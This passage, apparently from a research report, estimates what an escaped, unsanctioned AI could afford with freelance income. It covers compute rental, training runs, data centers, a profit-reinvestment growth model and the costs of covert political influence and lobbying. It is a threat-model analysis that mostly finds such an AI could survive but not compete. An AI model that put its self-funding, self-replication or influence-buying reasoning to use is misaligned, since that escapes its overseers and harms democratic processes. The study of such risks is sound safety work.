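Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks many times and learns from its scores, costs more because the model spends much of its time generating text, which uses the chips less fully. A large run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations at 10% utilization would cost $7.7 million, which the middle estimate would cover. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilization for such training in their discussion but 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 1%, the same run would cost $77 million, more than the middle estimate.

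The largest training run whose size is known is the one for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, at a rental price of about $2 an hour. At $2.74 an hour, it would cost $674 million. An AI earning the high estimate could pay for two such runs a year, while one earning the middle estimate would have to save for over thirteen years to pay for one. To finish a run in three months, the AI would also need 112,000 connected H100s running at once. Very few companies could supply that many, and they would want to know who the customer was.

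Grok 4 dates from 2025, and today's largest training runs are probably bigger. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Five times Grok 4's computing would cost $3.4 billion at the same price, well beyond the high estimate. This figure is an extrapolation, since developers rarely publish what it took to train their newest models. In an older, more modest forecast, Epoch AI predicted that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

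The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Developers spend most of their research computing on experiments, on generating training data and on models they never release.

| Developer | Research computing in one year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

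Denain and Wu's figures for the two Chinese companies suggest that MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs and Z.ai about $27 million. The middle income estimate could cover either sum, but it falls well short of either company's whole research budget. A developer that copies others' findings may need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

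An escaped AI may not need to pay for training. If it has a copy of its own weights, it already has a leading model, and it would need money for training only to improve or to keep up as other models overtook it.

### Data centers

Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center, among the largest now running, at $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over the life of the buildings and chips, that comes to about $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI's yearly figure rises to $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

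An income of $1.9 billion a year could cover 22% of the $8.5 billion. The high estimate of income would cover the operating cost alone, but no owner who had just spent $38 billion on a data center would let the AI use it for only that amount.

Owning computing hardware is much cheaper than renting it. In the model, each Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so a gigawatt powers about 550,000 chips. The owner's cost is then a little under $2 per GPU-hour, while a renter pays $9.52 for a B200, a chip of the same generation. An AI that cannot sign a contract for land or borrow against its assets would have to pay the renter's price.

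The sums are tiny compared with what the whole industry earns and spends. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November (Xinhua, 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). At that rate, it takes in $50 million in just under an hour and $1.9 billion in a day and a half. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so $50 million would cover about 11 hours of that spending.

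Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, so an unsanctioned AI with $500 million a year to spend would have outspent it that year. The same $500 million is about 1% of Anthropic's budget now.

| Need | Cost | Low ($35,000) | Middle ($50 million) | High ($1.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model on one H100 | $24,000 a year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One copy of a trillion-parameter model | $192,000 a year | Only while it has paid work | Yes | Yes |
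| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | $590 a run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 agents sharing servers | $9.6 million a year | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large reinforcement learning run | $7.7 million a run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Research computing on MiniMax's scale | $141 million a year | No | No | Yes |
| 1,000 copies on separate servers | $192 million a year | No | No, about 260 | Yes |
| Training run the size of Grok 4's | $674 million a run | No | No | Yes |
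| One-gigawatt data center | $8.5 billion a year | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's present computing | about $40 billion a year | No | No | No |

### Reinvesting the profits

At the middle case's prices, copies of the AI quickly earn enough to run more copies, and this loop, which Karnofsky describes, continues rapidly until the AI can find no more work.

Suppose the AI spends everything it receives in one month on computing for the next. In the middle case an accepted job brings in $340, of which $272 remains after selling costs, and it uses $100 of computing. Each dollar of computing therefore returns $2.72. Let *K* be the month's spending on computing, *m* the return on each dollar, and *S* the most that the AI can receive in a month after selling costs. Then

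$$K_{t+1} = \min(mK_t,\ S)$$

In the middle case, *S* is $6.6 million, a twelfth of $79 million. The AI starts with one eight-chip server, which costs $16,000 a month.

| Month | Spending on computing | H100s rented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,000 | 8 |
| 2 | $44,000 | 22 |
| 3 | $118,000 | 59 |
| 4 | $322,000 | 161 |
| 5 | $876,000 | 438 |
| 6 | $2.4 million | 1,190 |
| 7 | $6.5 million | 3,240 |
| 8 and after | $6.6 million | 3,290 |

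Growth stops in the eighth month at about 3,290 chips, of which only around 1,210 are doing paid work. The $50 million profit pays for the other 2,080, and renting more brings in no more orders. Without the limit on sales, the equation would put the AI's spending in the twelfth month at $965 million, more than clients spend in a month on all the world's freelance platforms.

The return on each dollar determines how soon the AI reaches the limit, and whether it gets there at all.

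| Assumption | Return per dollar of computing | What happens, starting from one server |
|---|---|---|
| Middle case | $2.72 | Fills its market in about six months |
| Price factor of 0.35 | $1.12 | Takes nearly four years |
| Computing costs $300 a job | $0.91 | Shrinks by about two thirds in a year |

The second row assumes that the AI could eventually sell the same number of jobs at the lower price. In the third, the AI would have to stop or find another source of money.

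Six months is too fast, even at the middle case's prices. Clients pay late, and some don't pay at all. The AI would have to go from completing 160 jobs in the first month to almost 24,000 in the sixth, and a seller with half a year's history would struggle to find that many clients. The limit on sales also came from a yearly average that allowed for closed accounts, so in practice sales would drop suddenly when accounts were closed. None of this changes the level at which growth stops, which depends on *S*.

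Even the rapid fall in the cost of AI does little to raise that level. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost falls about thirteenfold a year. Since chip rents have been rising, the savings must come from better models and software and from newer chips that do more for the money. If computing for the paid jobs became free, the middle case's profit would rise from $50 million to only $79 million, assuming that clients paid the same prices, which they probably wouldn't.

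The number of agents the profit could pay for could change much more. At Roodman's rate, $50 million would run about 68,000 agents of today's quality a year from now, compared with 5,200 today. Other companies' agents would become cheaper just as quickly. The extra agents would find no more freelance work, but they could do other things, such as trading or research, where income has a different limit.

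### Influence that costs little

Some political influence costs so little that money is hardly a limit. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that posed as Americans online, bought only about $100,000 of advertising on Facebook around the 2016 US election, and most of its material was ordinary posts produced by its staff. US prosecutors put the budget of the wider operation, which also had targets outside the United States, at more than $1.25 million a month by September 2016, a rate of more than $15 million a year.

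Other influence campaigns have involved similar sums. In 2024, prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee media company that paid well-known commentators for videos. In Moldova, police said a network run from Russia moved $39 million to voters in the two months around the 2024 election and referendum on joining the European Union. In Romania, a little-known candidate who reported spending nothing won the first round of the 2024 presidential election. Officials said one supporter had paid TikTok users $381,000, and the constitutional court annulled the vote.

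The middle estimate could pay for any of these, but wouldn't necessarily buy the result. Moldova's referendum passed narrowly despite the payments. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied Americans who saw the Russian company's posts on Twitter in 2016 and found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in their opinions or votes. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of them already identified strongly as Republicans. Romania is the best example of small sums apparently having a large effect, but nobody knows how many votes the paid videos changed.

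An AI would save mainly on staff. The Russian company employed several hundred people, and 400 agents would cost about $3.8 million a year to run. But the company already had enough to post. Its difficulty was finding readers who would believe the posts, and that gets harder when everyone else can produce text cheaply too.

### Influence that costs billions

Campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026). AI had made the ads cheap to produce. The money went on showing them to voters, and television time costs the same whoever wrote the script. The tracking firm AdImpact had forecast $10.8 billion in total political advertising for the 2025–26 election cycle.

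Spending on a single competitive Senate race can equal ten years of income at the middle estimate. Candidates and outside groups spent roughly half a billion dollars on the Ohio race in 2024, the last election cycle with complete spending reports. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025, the year before the election, to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

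Organisations reported spending about $4.4 billion on US federal lobbying in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics. The largest spender, the National Association of Realtors, spent about $86 million. OpenAI spent only $1.8 million that year and still got meetings easily, because officials wanted to hear from it. An unknown client with the same budget would get much less access.

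| Spending | Amount | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian company's Facebook ads around 2016 | about $100,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's federal lobbying in 2024 | $1.8 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| RT's payments to the Tennessee company | nearly $10 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Russian online operation, one year | $15 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Payments to Moldovan voters | $39 million | No | Yes, with most of a year's income | Yes |
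| Largest federal lobbying client in 2024 | $86 million | No | No | Yes |
| Leading the Future, raised in 2025 | $125 million | No | No | Yes |
| Promotion of AI-generated midterm ads | $187 million | No | No | Yes |
| Ohio Senate race in 2024 | about $500 million | No | No | Yes |
| All US federal lobbying in 2024 | $4.4 billion | No | No | No |

The "yes" answers mean only that the AI would have enough money, and spending it would be harder. American lobbyists have to name their clients in quarterly reports, and political committees have to name their larger donors. Foreigners cannot legally spend money on US elections. Some nonprofit groups can keep their donors secret, but they still need directors, bank accounts and tax filings. No law was written with an AI donor in mind, but an unsanctioned AI couldn't sign the forms truthfully.

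An unsanctioned AI would have to work through people to buy influence. A lobbyist has to meet officials in person, and a political committee needs a person as its treasurer. Each of them would want to know where the money came from, and any of them could keep it or go to the police. The AI could not sue to get it back. It would also need more people as it spent more.

These rules don't stop everyone. US prosecutors said that Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, used more than $100 million of customers' money for donations in the 2022 elections, some of it in other people's names. This came out only after FTX collapsed. But politicians took his money because they knew him as a rich young businessman. A sudden $50 million from an unknown donor would attract reporters' attention much sooner.

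### Enough to survive, too little to compete

The size of the freelance market would do little to stop an unsanctioned AI from earning enough to keep itself running. Renting an eight-chip server costs about 0.2% of the middle case's yearly sales. If the AI lost 99% of its expected business, its sales would still be five times the rent, although fees and other costs would take part of that. The AI could still fail if it couldn't open an account, receive payment or find a company willing to rent to it.

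There is much less reason to worry that labor income would let such an AI buy its way to the front of the industry. Anthropic's computing now costs about $40 billion a year, while all the work worldwide that is open to an unknown remote seller comes to about $33 billion. An AI that won every one of those jobs, including those no AI can yet do, and had no costs still could not cover that one company's computing bill. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, while spending on Upwork and Fiverr is falling.

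The high estimate complicates this second reading, because $1.9 billion would pay for both a training run the size of Grok 4's and an entire Senate race. But that estimate requires every input to be at its high value. At the top of the more realistic range, the AI would sell about $690 million of work a year, and would have around $350 million left if it kept half, as in the middle case. That is almost as much as MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on research computing in a year, and both released models that people use.

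An AI also needs less money if it can use models that others have paid to train. It could download each new open-weight model for free and fine-tune it for a few hundred dollars. On the middle estimate of its income, it could then run thousands of agents on a model some months behind the best.
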